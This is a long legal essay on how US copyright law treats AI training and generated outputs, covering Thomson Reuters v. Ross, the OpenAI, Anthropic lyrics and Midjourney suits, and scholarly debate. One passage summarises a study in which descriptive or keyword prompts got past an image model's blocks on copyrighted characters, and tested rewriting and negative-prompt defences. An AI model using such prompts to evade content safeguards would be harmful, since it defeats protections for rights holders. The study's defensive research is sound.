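In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters at first instance, revising his 2023 decision to leave the question of transformative use for trial. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that differed from the wording of the opinions and closely resembled the memo questions. Judge Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could deny copying for 2,243 of those headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he found that the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the second and third, which favoured Ross. He considered the use non-transformative because Ross had taken the headnotes to help develop a competing research tool.

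Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called that conclusion puzzling. Bibas had acknowledged under the third factor that Ross's outputs were uncopyrighted opinions and did not replicate the headnotes. Sag thought this should have mattered to the first factor too, as it had in Google Books and the plagiarism detector case, neither of which Bibas considered. Bibas did address *Sega v. Accolade*, but distinguished it partly because it concerned computer code, and partly because Accolade had to copy the code to reach the ideas in it, while Ross could have written questions without Westlaw's help.

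Ross appealed. One question on appeal was whether fair use protected the internal use of headnotes to train a search engine with "only non-infringing outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, reported that at the June 2026 hearing, judges of the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, spent much of the time on whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* adds that Ross conceded its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user "at some level". Ross relied on the same court's April decision that a website called UpCodes probably made fair use of technical standards when it republished them word for word. But those standards had become part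 of building codes, and UpCodes was telling people what the law required, while Ross was using Westlaw's summaries of the law to build another way to search it.

The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on fair use and AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough to qualify for copyright, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aspiring to compete directly with their owner. Ross's advertisements compared its service with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search feature.

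The decision means that a developer cannot rely on non-infringing outputs alone. The court considered what the product was used for, not just the text it showed users. Ross, like the headnotes, helped lawyers find the passage that settles a point. That similarity is harder to establish for a general-purpose language model, which may draft a contract for one user and explain a chemistry problem to another.

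#### The dispute over the appeal ruling

Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, had backed Ross's fair use argument. In its brief, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that judges should look at the purpose of the use, even if the two users have similar business aims. It also argued that copying to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative when the system does not reproduce the original, and that this principle extends beyond computer programs. *Sega* gives some support to the first point, since Accolade won even though its games competed with Sega's.

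Accolade needed Sega's code, but Ross's contractors used headnotes because they offered "an easy way" to frame questions. That weakens Ross's position because, after *Warhol*, convenience is a poor reason to take someone's expression for a product whose purpose overlaps with the original's.

After the appeal, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) said the court had misapplied the merger doctrine and done a disservice to fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be stated in so few ways that protecting the wording would also protect the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes. Westlaw tells its editors to be accurate, to follow the court's language in general and to keep each note to 800 characters where possible, which leaves little room for choice. But Bibas had limited his finding to headnotes whose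 wording differed markedly from the opinions, so the editors had evidently made some choices, though that does not settle how many good alternatives they had.

The Copyright Alliance drew the opposite lesson for pending cases. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to reach beyond search tools. But the Third Circuit noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test the ruling in generative AI cases almost immediately.

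The distinction can help either side. A generative model has many more uses than a legal search engine, so it is harder to argue that the model shares any particular book's purpose. But a generative model also produces expression, which Ross's tool did not. A company that trained a model on detective novels to sell new detective novels would resemble Ross more than Meta did, and would compete with works much closer to the core of what copyright protects than headnotes are.

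### A matter of degree

In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office thought that training a generative model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, because training turns the collection into a system that can respond to a wide range of new situations. But the Office also thought that how transformative the use is depends on what the model can do and how the developer deploys it. On this view, two products trained on the same data can have fair use arguments of very different strength.

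The Office placed research models and closed systems for tasks that do not substitute for the originals near the favourable end of its scale. It placed training a model to produce outputs substantially similar to its training works at the other end, and many commercial products in between. It gave the example of an audio model trained on sound recordings. Using the model to remove distortion from recordings serves a quite different purpose from that of the music. But songs generated by the model appeal to listeners for the same reasons as the recordings, and the Office would call that use "at best, modestly transformative" even when no song is substantially similar to an earlier one. It also thought that effective guardrails against infringing outputs should help the developer's case.

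The Office rejected two arguments for treating all training as transformative. The first was that training extracts only information about language. The Office replied that models absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is close to the essence of written expression. The second was that training resembles human learning. The Office replied that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer makes perfect copies and the system analyses them at superhuman speed. It added that wanting to learn does not entitle a student to copy every textbook. Alsup adopted the comparison with human learning about six weeks later.

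These views do not bind courts, though the Office said it expected no substantive changes before the final version. They help explain how the first-factor results in *Kadrey* and *Ross* can both be right, because *Kadrey* involved a general-purpose model and *Ross* a specialised competitor.

The weakness of a sliding scale is that a developer copies the books before it knows every product that someone will build on the model, and a company that releases its weights cannot control later uses. The Office's approach works best when the developer trains and deploys the model itself. If an outside firm adapts a general model to imitate one publisher's thrillers, it seems fairer to examine that firm's use separately than to reassess the original training.

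### What outputs can prove about training

Sag would judge transformativeness by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". He finds in *Google Books*, *Sega* and the plagiarism detector case a rule that technical copying is fair if it does not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience, unless there is significant market harm of another kind. A model that is trained on the lighthouse novel and then generates text about tides has not communicated the novel to anyone. If ordinary users could readily get whole chapters from the model, the developer would be supplying the book and would lose the rule's protection.

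Much depends on what counts as "realistic" here. A researcher may extract a passage from a model by giving it the preceding page and sampling thousands of answers, which few customers would do. Discounting such results makes sense when the issue is what the product communicates to the public. It makes less sense for a model with public weights, because anyone can remove the filters and automate the prompts. Courts will need evidence about actual use, which the developer usually holds.

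Sag's test explains *Bartz* and *Kadrey* well. *Ross* is harder to explain because Ross's results didn't communicate any headnotes. Sag can account for the case only through his exception for market harm, but the Third Circuit treated similarity of purpose as a separate reason against fair use.

Edward Lee, the law professor who runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World, separates training from outputs more sharply. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), he defends copying to develop AI models as a fair use with a technological and research purpose. Outputs then need a separate analysis for each use, which follows the method of *Warhol*. This assigns responsibility sensibly, because one user's infringing request would not make the training of the whole model unlawful, and that user's output would still infringe even if the training was lawful.

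A court that separates training from output must still decide how to describe the purpose of training. "Developing a new technology" describes almost any training run, including Ross's. For a model trained to write thrillers, "producing thrillers for thriller readers" may be more exact. *Warhol* does not settle which description to use, and Lee's approach favours developers mainly if courts adopt the broad one. When a developer trains a model for one narrow commercial purpose, a court can hardly assess the training without considering what the model is meant to produce.

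Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) that developers copy works to exploit their expressive content, and that this copying needs a justification even if no output infringes. The statute supports her on the need for a justification, because the reproduction right covers even copies that nobody else sees. *Ross* also supports her, as does Alsup's ruling that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, which he made without finding that any of it had reached a user.

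Charlesworth's further claim, that training takes expression in a way the earlier technical cases did not, is more contestable. Google's index and the plagiarism detector also processed every word of the works they copied. But the products differ. Google told readers where a phrase appeared, while a language model uses patterns from the books to write prose that people may read instead of other prose. The older cases are therefore an imperfect guide, as she says. But if using those patterns itself took protected expression, copyright would begin to cover style and technique, which section 102(b) leaves free. Charlesworth can answer that she objects to the copying, not the learning. On that argument, her case is strongest where a licence was readily available or where the developer took the works from a pirate site.

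These scholars disagree about how some uses of a model bear on its training. Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on the lighthouse novel to summarise patients' notes, a publisher uses it to write sea stories with new characters, and a fan site uses it to print chapters of the novel. All three scholars can agree that the fan site's copies raise a separate infringement problem and that the training gives the site no protection. The hospital's use communicates none of the novel, so Sag would count it in favour of the training. They disagree most about the publisher's stories. Because these contain no protected expression from the novel, Sag and Lee would say that the stories themselves need no defence. Charlesworth would cite them as evidence that the developer copied novels for the value of their writing. The Copyright Office would probably call the publisher's use modestly transformative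 and then consider the market.

The Office's position seems the most workable of these for a court judging a single product. It gives weight to clean outputs, as Sag does, without making them a complete defence. But its results are the hardest to predict, which matters to a developer deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and to an author deciding whether to sue.

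### The motions before Judge Stein

The next major ruling may come from Manhattan. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined about a dozen suits by authors, news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question and related claims without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say that the companies copied without a licence to build products that compete with the originals. Microsoft's motion covers the books and news articles behind its Copilot assistant, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

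Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from non-parties. OpenAI had already quoted 20 briefs that support fair use, including one from the US government. The executive branch has thus taken a position more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's in 2025. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

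The briefs also disagree about how much weight the two California decisions deserve. Sag, who formally supports neither party, says that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* announced no new rule and applied two decades of cases on technical copying. The Copyright Alliance calls reliance on the two decisions misplaced, arguing that AI training is not transformative, that *Warhol* significantly undermined the older cases, and that a transformative purpose would not decide fair use anyway. Chhabria accepted that last point in *Kadrey*, even though he ruled for Meta. His reasoning departs from the pattern Liu found in earlier decisions, where a transformative use almost always won.

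None of these rulings binds Stein. He must follow the Second Circuit, whose decision in *Google Books* excused the copying of whole books but relied on tight limits on what users could see. His case also differs from *Bartz* because some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's models have reproduced or closely paraphrased their work. He could find the training fair and still send those output claims to a jury. He could also treat the outputs as evidence of whether the training was fair, which Alsup did not have to do.

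## When does generated text infringe?

If the claims over ChatGPT's outputs reach a jury, the jurors will compare particular texts with particular works. Generated text ranges from word-for-word copies, through close paraphrases, detailed summaries, sequels and mash-ups, to new works that share only a theme with something in the training data. US judges have ruled on several of these kinds of text, but mostly at the start of a case, before either side has proved anything.

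### The claim that every output infringes

Some early plaintiffs tried to make the comparison unnecessary by claiming that everything a model writes infringes the books it trained on.

Judge Chhabria rejected this theory in a short order in *Kadrey v. Meta* in November 2023, nineteen months before he ruled on fair use. The plaintiffs claimed that the Llama models were themselves derivative works because they could not function without expressive information from the plaintiffs' books. Lemley and Cooper report that Chhabria called this "nonsensical". He also dismissed the claim about outputs, because the complaint did not describe the contents of any output, let alone one that adapted a plaintiff's book.

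In February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the "every output" claim in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* but did not rule on the dispute over training. According to TorrentFreak's *Court Dismisses Authors’ Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI*, OpenAI had not asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim, and the authors could amend the claims she dismissed.

In *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, the Udio case, Judge Hellerstein dismissed the derivative-work claim because the complaint lacked specific allegations, and gave the musician Tony Justice 30 days to add them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026). The judge did not rule that Udio's songs were lawful, and Justice could still pursue the claim by identifying songs that copied his.

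Lemley and Cooper trace the requirement of substantial similarity behind these dismissals to *Litchfield v. Spielberg*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision about the film *E.T.* Without that requirement, they argue, plaintiffs could use the derivative-work right to get around the limits on the right to make copies. The plaintiffs' theory would also have had absurd results, because a chatbot's answer to a question about income tax would infringe every novel, lyric and newspaper column in the training data, and the user would need permission from all their owners. To win a claim that an output infringes, authors have to present that output as evidence.

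### Copies and close paraphrases

In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, the Times gave the court more than 100 pages of examples in which ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had allegedly repeated its articles. According to MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims, US judge finds* (2025), examples like these helped persuade Judge Stein in April 2025 to let the Times and other news organisations pursue claims of contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that the direct infringement claims also went forward, but that the judge dismissed the unfair competition claims.

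When a chatbot prints most of an article word for word, substantial similarity is rarely in doubt. The copy also substitutes for the article, since it gives the reader the same news. The developer can still argue that the prompts were contrived, that the particular use was fair, or that the user made the copy. A later section covers this last question of liability. But a single repeated sentence may be too little to infringe.

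Changing the words does little to avoid infringement if the new text follows the old one line by line. In a 1947 case that Lemley and Cooper quote, the Ninth Circuit said that infringement includes copying with "colorable alterations to disguise the piracy". Infringement does not depend on intent, so generated text can infringe even if nobody meant to disguise the copying.

Paraphrase is harder to judge in factual writing. If a newspaper reports that a city closed a bridge on Tuesday after an inspector found a crack, anyone may repeat those facts. The reporter might also describe the inspector on his knees with a torch, feeling along the girder. If he did kneel there, that fact is also free to use, but the sentences describing it are the reporter's. A paraphrase of a news article can therefore stay very close to the original in content and still take almost nothing that copyright protects.

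### Summaries of news

Stein drew that distinction in the same April 2025 opinion, finding that certain summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. He later explained, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), that those summaries repeated unprotected elements such as facts and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

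Seven months later another judge of the same court, Colleen McMahon, let a claim over news summaries proceed. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, sued the Canadian developer Cohere over its Command family of models. Part of their complaint concerned "substitutive summaries", which readers might use in place of the articles. Cohere answered that Command put abstracted facts into new sentences, and that any copying of the publishers' wording was minimal.

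McMahon refused to dismiss the claim, holding that the publishers had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). Mondaq's *Déjà Sue* notes that some outputs allegedly copied entire paragraphs verbatim. That detail largely reconciles her ruling with Stein's, because a text that reprints whole paragraphs is partly a copy. *Cohere* is weak support for the idea that a summary infringes when it only restates the news in new words.

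The word "substitutive" can also mislead, because it describes harm to the market, which matters under the fourth fair use factor, after a court has found copying of protected expression. If a chatbot tells a reader everything she wanted to know about the bridge, the newspaper loses her visit, but it has a copyright claim over the answer only if the answer copied its sentences.

### Summaries and sequels of novels

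The facts in a novel differ from real facts because the author made them up. In his ruling of 27 October 2025, Stein treated invented plots much as the court in *Castle Rock* treated the invented "facts" of *Seinfeld*.

The authors in the combined OpenAI cases alleged that ChatGPT could summarise their books and outline sequels to them. OpenAI moved to dismiss the claim over outputs, arguing that the complaint neither attached nor quoted any of the offending text. The authors then filed examples with their reply, and Stein treated these as part of the complaint. He relied on two, both about George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights*, 2025).

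One output was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. According to Dike, Ding and Webb in *Authors’ Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*, it introduced the Seven Kingdoms and the Iron Throne, told the prologue in which mysterious creatures attack the men who guard the Wall, followed the main strands of the plot, and named the principal characters and places. Stein acknowledged that the summary left out many twists, but he thought it condensed the novel's setting, plot and characters and conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work".

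He applied the Second Circuit's "more discerning observer" test. Because a novel mixes protected elements with stock characters, standard scenes and abstract ideas, the court sets aside the unprotected material and compares what is left. He said in a footnote that the simpler test, which considers an ordinary observer's reaction to the works, would have led to the same result.

Stein's ruling is more persuasive about plot than about tone. Section 101 lists abridgments and condensations among derivative works, so a text that retells a novel's invented events in order is an obvious candidate. But a summary conveys little of how a long novel feels to read, and Stein's reference to shared "themes" adds nothing, because themes are ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. His reasoning could also cover a detailed encyclopedia entry or a study guide. Their publishers would then have to argue fair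 use, though many would have good arguments. The amount of detail therefore matters a great deal, and anyone may still write that *A Game of Thrones* is about noble families fighting over a throne.

The other example was an outline for an alternative sequel titled "A Dance with Shadows". In it, Lady Elra, a new character distantly related to the Targaryen family, raises an army to claim the throne. Robb Stark makes a surprise alliance with Renly Baratheon, and his brother Bran travels south instead of north. Although these events are new, Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the outline substantially similar because it incorporated setting, plot and characters from Martin's books.

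A sequel can have a weaker fair use defence than a summary even though it contains more new material. The summary may help a reader decide whether to read the book or remember what happened in it. The sequel offers readers who enjoyed the book another story about the same people, and supplying such stories is ordinarily the author's business. After *Warhol*, the new events in the sequel count for little unless they serve a different purpose. A court therefore cannot decide whether a generated text is fair use just from how much the model changed.

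Stein expressly left fair use open. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) quotes Stein as saying it was enough that the plaintiffs had alleged "some outputs" a reasonable jury could find similar. The Times, the novelists and the publishers suing Cohere can therefore continue their cases, but none of the three rulings found that an output infringed. The novelists will also need more than two examples to prove infringement across a large class of books.

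### Song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

*Concord v. Anthropic* has reached a later stage and puts much of the scale before one judge. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over lyrics to songs by artists including Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). Lyrics make a useful test because they are short enough for a chatbot to print a complete song in one answer, and a four-line chorus may be the best-known part.

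The publishers moved for partial summary judgment on 23 March 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises their case. They say that Anthropic copied the lyrics to all 499 songs in the suit to train Claude, and that, when asked, Claude supplied the lyrics, distorted versions of them and newly written substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ because the authors in those cases had shown no infringing output. They also say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

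Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. It argues that the lyrics were collected with web text that included billions of other copyrighted works, and that training on them was a transformative fair use. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports its arguments about outputs. Anthropic says that it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples.

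The last point is only partly persuasive. Tests by investigators can show that Claude was able to print a song, but not how often ordinary customers asked for one, which affects the harm to the market. In December 2025, Anthropic asked the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs from their testing, according to Law360.

In August the publishers argued that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, as it claimed, it had no justification under *Warhol* for copying them. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) also reports their argument that using Claude for coding or drug research has nothing to do with lyrics. The argument about need is more persuasive for outputs than for training. Google did not need any particular book for its search index either, and the Second Circuit still held that the scanning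 was fair use. But needing a broad collection of language for training does not justify a chatbot printing all of a particular song.

The Authors Guild and trade bodies for record companies and music publishers filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic, as did technology trade associations and a group of copyright professors. *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, discloses that its author took part in the professors' brief.

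#### What counts as a mash-up?

Judge Eumi Lee had planned to hear the motions in July. After the publishers moved to drop their secondary liability claims, she paused the case for 90 days, partly to coordinate it with newer suits, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) explains. The hearing took place in San Jose on 21 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, said that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be too, and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

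She was less patient at a second hearing on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said it was an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

She had good reason to want categories, because "mash-up" can describe texts with different legal positions. If Claude works a few common phrases from two songs into a new verse, it may have taken too little from either to infringe, and Lee would not need to consider fair use. If it alternates the complete choruses of both, the result is probably similar to each of them. Lee would then have to consider *ComicMix*, a Ninth Circuit precedent that binds her, about a book combining Dr. Seuss and *Star Trek*. Like that book, a blend of two hits requested for fun comments on neither source, which weakens the fair use defense.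 A version that uses one song to mock the other's idea of romance has a much stronger defense, at least against the owner of the mocked song.

Her remark therefore fits existing law for some mash-ups but is harder to reconcile with it for others. It was also a comment from the bench, so she is free to abandon it.

The publishers' other groups are easier to classify. A complete copy of a lyric serves the same purpose as the original, so fair use would need a special reason, such as close criticism of the whole text. A Munich court has held that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright, though under German law. A new lyric that takes no protected lines from the 499 songs does not infringe them, even if a singer uses it instead of paying a songwriter. The publishers can still cite such lyrics as evidence of market dilution when they argue about training, but that is separate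 from arguing that the lyrics are derivative works.

By early December 2026 Lee had not published a decision. The publishers had filed a second suit in January, seeking $3 billion. On 4 November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

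### One story and four outputs

An invented story, *The Last Ferry*, shows how the tests apply to a single text. It is 3,000 words long, and a magazine sells it online for two dollars. Ines Marrow sells tickets for a river ferry. Every evening an old man in a yellow coat buys a return ticket, but the last boat comes back without him. One night Ines crosses with him and finds him laying a table for two in the flooded kitchen of the house where his wife drowned. At dawn he rows himself home. Ines says nothing about it, but from then on she sells him a single ticket at half the price, until in the last scene he asks for a return.

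Suppose a developer trained a model on the story without a licence, so access is not in doubt. The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, favours the author in every version below because the story is fiction.

A user asks for the text, and the model prints a near-copy of 2,000 words with a few adjectives changed. It is substantially similar to the original on any test. It also serves the purpose for which the magazine sells the story, which is reading it. Because the model has supplied two thirds of the story, the user has less reason to pay two dollars for it. All four fair use factors favour the author. A critic could justify quoting the kitchen scene to discuss it, but could hardly justify quoting 2,000 words.

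**A detailed summary.** The model recounts every scene in 400 words, including the last request, and uses none of the author's sentences. On Stein's approach a jury could, but need not, find this similar, since the yellow coat, the table for two and the half-price ticket are all inventions. If it did, fair use would depend on the summary's purpose. A student who has read the story and wants to check the order of events before an exam has a different purpose from a business that sells "great stories in two minutes". The third factor is mixed, because the summary takes the whole plot but none of the prose. The fourth is also mixed, because the ending depends on surprise and some people who know it won't buy the story, but others read fiction mainly for the writing. The student's summary is probably fair and the business's probably isn't. A one-line description, that a ticket clerk finds out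 why a passenger never comes back, takes only the premise, so it doesn't need a fair use defence.

**A mash-up.** The user asks for a crossover with Inspector Vail, the hero of another living author's detective novels. Vail hears of the missing passenger, questions Ines and searches the flooded kitchen. The model has kept the story's characters and its central scene, so similarity is likely. If the crossover only combines the two works for entertainment, *ComicMix* weighs against fair use, because the crossover entertains the same sort of reader, comments on neither source, and is a kind of work that authors may license.

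Suppose that the user asks for Vail's official report on the case, written to expose what is wrong with the story. Vail records that Ines left a grieving man alone every night in a dangerous building, gave him a discount and considered herself kind. The report has to borrow Ines and the kitchen to make its point, and few people would read it as a replacement for the original, so it is probably fair use of *The Last Ferry*. That does not protect the use of Vail, because the report uses him only as a means of mocking that story. His author could have a separate claim if copyright protects the character and the report takes enough of him.

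**A new story on the same theme.** The user asks for "something like *The Last Ferry*". The model writes about a night-bus driver who notices that a widow rides to the terminus and back because her flat is too quiet, and starts saving her the seat by the heater. Both stories concern a transport worker, a bereaved passenger and a small kindness, but they share no characters, scenes or sentences. They are not substantially similar, so no court would reach the fair use factors, even if the magazine printed the bus story and turned down the first author's next submission. The answer would change if the model took these incidents from *The Last Ferry*, even though it moved them to a bus: the driver follows the widow to a ruined kitchen, finds her laying a table for two, begins charging her half fare and, in the last scene, hears her ask for a return.

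## When do generated characters and artistic styles infringe?

A court could compare each version of *The Last Ferry* with one original text, but a generated picture often has no single original to compare it with. If a user asks an image model for Darth Vader ironing a shirt, probably no frame of any *Star Wars* film matches the result. The picture may still infringe, because copyright protects a well-developed character in any pose or scene. By contrast, an artist has no copyright claim against a picture that borrows only her style, even if her admirers would take it for her work. Written fiction has characters and styles too, but in a picture both are visible at a glance, and users of image models ask for them by name.

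### Which characters copyright protects

The Copyright Act does not list characters among the kinds of work it covers, but courts protect a sufficiently developed character as part of the films, comics or books in which it appears. Without this protection, anyone could sell new comics about Spider-Man by drawing him in new poses.

The Ninth Circuit set out its test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, as seen in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. The court held that the car was itself a protected character. It set three requirements:

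1. The character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities.
2. It must be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits, though its appearance may change.
3. It must be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression. A magician in standard magician's clothes does not qualify.

The Batmobile met the Ninth Circuit's test for protecting characters because every version was a high-tech, bat-themed car that helped Batman fight crime. But in *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the court refused protection to the Moodsters, five colour-coded creatures that each stood for an emotion. Their creator had accused Disney of copying them in *Inside Out*. Copyright does not protect the idea of linking colours to emotions, and the Moodsters' looks and names had changed between versions. In 2025 the court also rejected a claim over "Eleanor",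 the name used in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films for a series of Ford Mustangs that varied in colour, model and condition.

The test suits large studios because they have kept their characters consistent for decades. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed against the image generator Midjourney, repeatedly uses the language of *Towle*, describing the "conceptual and physical qualities" that make each character recognisable. Elsa from *Frozen*, for example, is a princess who controls ice and snow, wears a glittering blue dress and has flowing, light blond hair. Anyone may draw a princess with power over ice, but a picture that combines all these details probably depicts Elsa.

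Snow White, Aladdin, Mulan and the Little Mermaid, all characters in the complaint, come from stories long out of copyright, so Disney can claim only what its artists added. A generated picture of a girl in a cottage with seven dwarfs takes nothing from Disney unless the girl or the dwarfs look like those in its 1937 film.

### The Snoopy problem

In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), Sag called the way models learn characters the "Snoopy problem." A model trained on thousands of captioned pictures of coffee mugs can draw the features that mugs share, which nobody owns. A model trained on thousands of pictures of Snoopy learns shared features in the same way, but those features make up the character, which copyright protects. Sag concluded that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

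Removing duplicate pictures from the training data does not solve this problem, because the pictures of Snoopy can all be different. Checking each output against the training images may not help either, since a picture of Snoopy in a new pose matches none of them. The problem also limits Sag's own defence of training, which depends on models not communicating original expression to the public. That condition is easier to meet for an obscure novel than for Snoopy, whose picture appears all over the web.

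*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily users could generate copyrighted characters. The study tested five image models and one video model on 50 famous characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Another AI model, GPT-4V, judged whether each character was recognisable in the output, with 82.5 per cent accuracy.

Most of their results come from an image model called Playground v2.5. The model produced about 60 per cent of the characters when prompted with only their names, and about 48 per cent when prompted with descriptions of about 60 words that left the names out. The researchers then tried prompts made of the words that appeared most often beside each character's name in the captions of LAION, a collection of web images that developers have used for training. Five of these words worked almost as well as the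 long description, and twenty worked better. Sometimes two were enough, as with "videogame, plumber", which consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

The long descriptions are weak evidence of accidental copying, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to fit particular characters. Someone who types 60 words about a moustached plumber in a red cap and blue overalls probably wants Mario. The two-word prompt is more troubling, since a user could type it without thinking of Nintendo and still get Mario. A picture that people readily identify as Mario is likely to be substantially similar to him, although recognisability is not the legal test.

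He and colleagues also tested safeguards. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named Mario or Batman, but some descriptions got past its controls. On Playground, the number of recognisable characters fell from about 30 out of 50 to 14 when a language model rewrote the prompt in more generic terms. Adding a negative prompt (a list of things for the system to avoid) with the character's name and associated keywords reduced the number to about four, and the pictures fitted the user's general request at least as well as before. The two measures together worked less well on the video model, where 11 characters remained.

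To use this method, the developer must first work out which character a prompt is likely to produce. The researchers assumed that the developer could do this, which is realistic for Mario but much less so for the hero of a small webcomic. However, a model is also less likely to have learned the webcomic hero.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

These models are several generations old, so the percentages are now history. The studios' examples from Midjourney in 2025 follow the same pattern. Their complaint sets Midjourney's outputs beside pictures of the original characters and gives the prompt for each. Most of the prompts name the character, as in "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", and several ask for a "movie still" or "screencap". But "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*

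Disney and Universal call Midjourney's service "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. They say that Midjourney made $300 million in 2024 and ignored their requests to stop. They also argue that it could block their characters, since it already blocks violent and nude images. Warner Bros. sued a few months later, and the court has combined the two cases. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, lists Superman, Scooby-Doo and Bugs Bunny among the characters now at issue.

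#### Midjourney's fair use defence

In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) defended training and outputs separately. It said that its models had trained on billions of public images, only a small fraction of which might contain frames from the studios' films, and that extracting statistical information from the images was a transformative use. It cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but the studios have dozens of pages of allegedly infringing outputs, which the plaintiffs in those cases largely lacked.

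Midjourney also said that its model synthesises a new image "from scratch" rather than retrieving a stored one. This may matter to whether the model contains copies, but it is a weak answer to the claim that its outputs infringe, because a new picture can still depict an existing character, as when an illustrator draws Yoda from memory.

Midjourney's better argument about outputs is that people have lawful reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, social commentary and criticism. Midjourney said it cannot know whether an image infringes unless the owner notifies it and it learns how someone is using the image. This fits *Warhol*'s use-by-use approach. Bloomberg's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that these differences in use are likely to force plaintiffs to litigate each alleged infringement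 separately.

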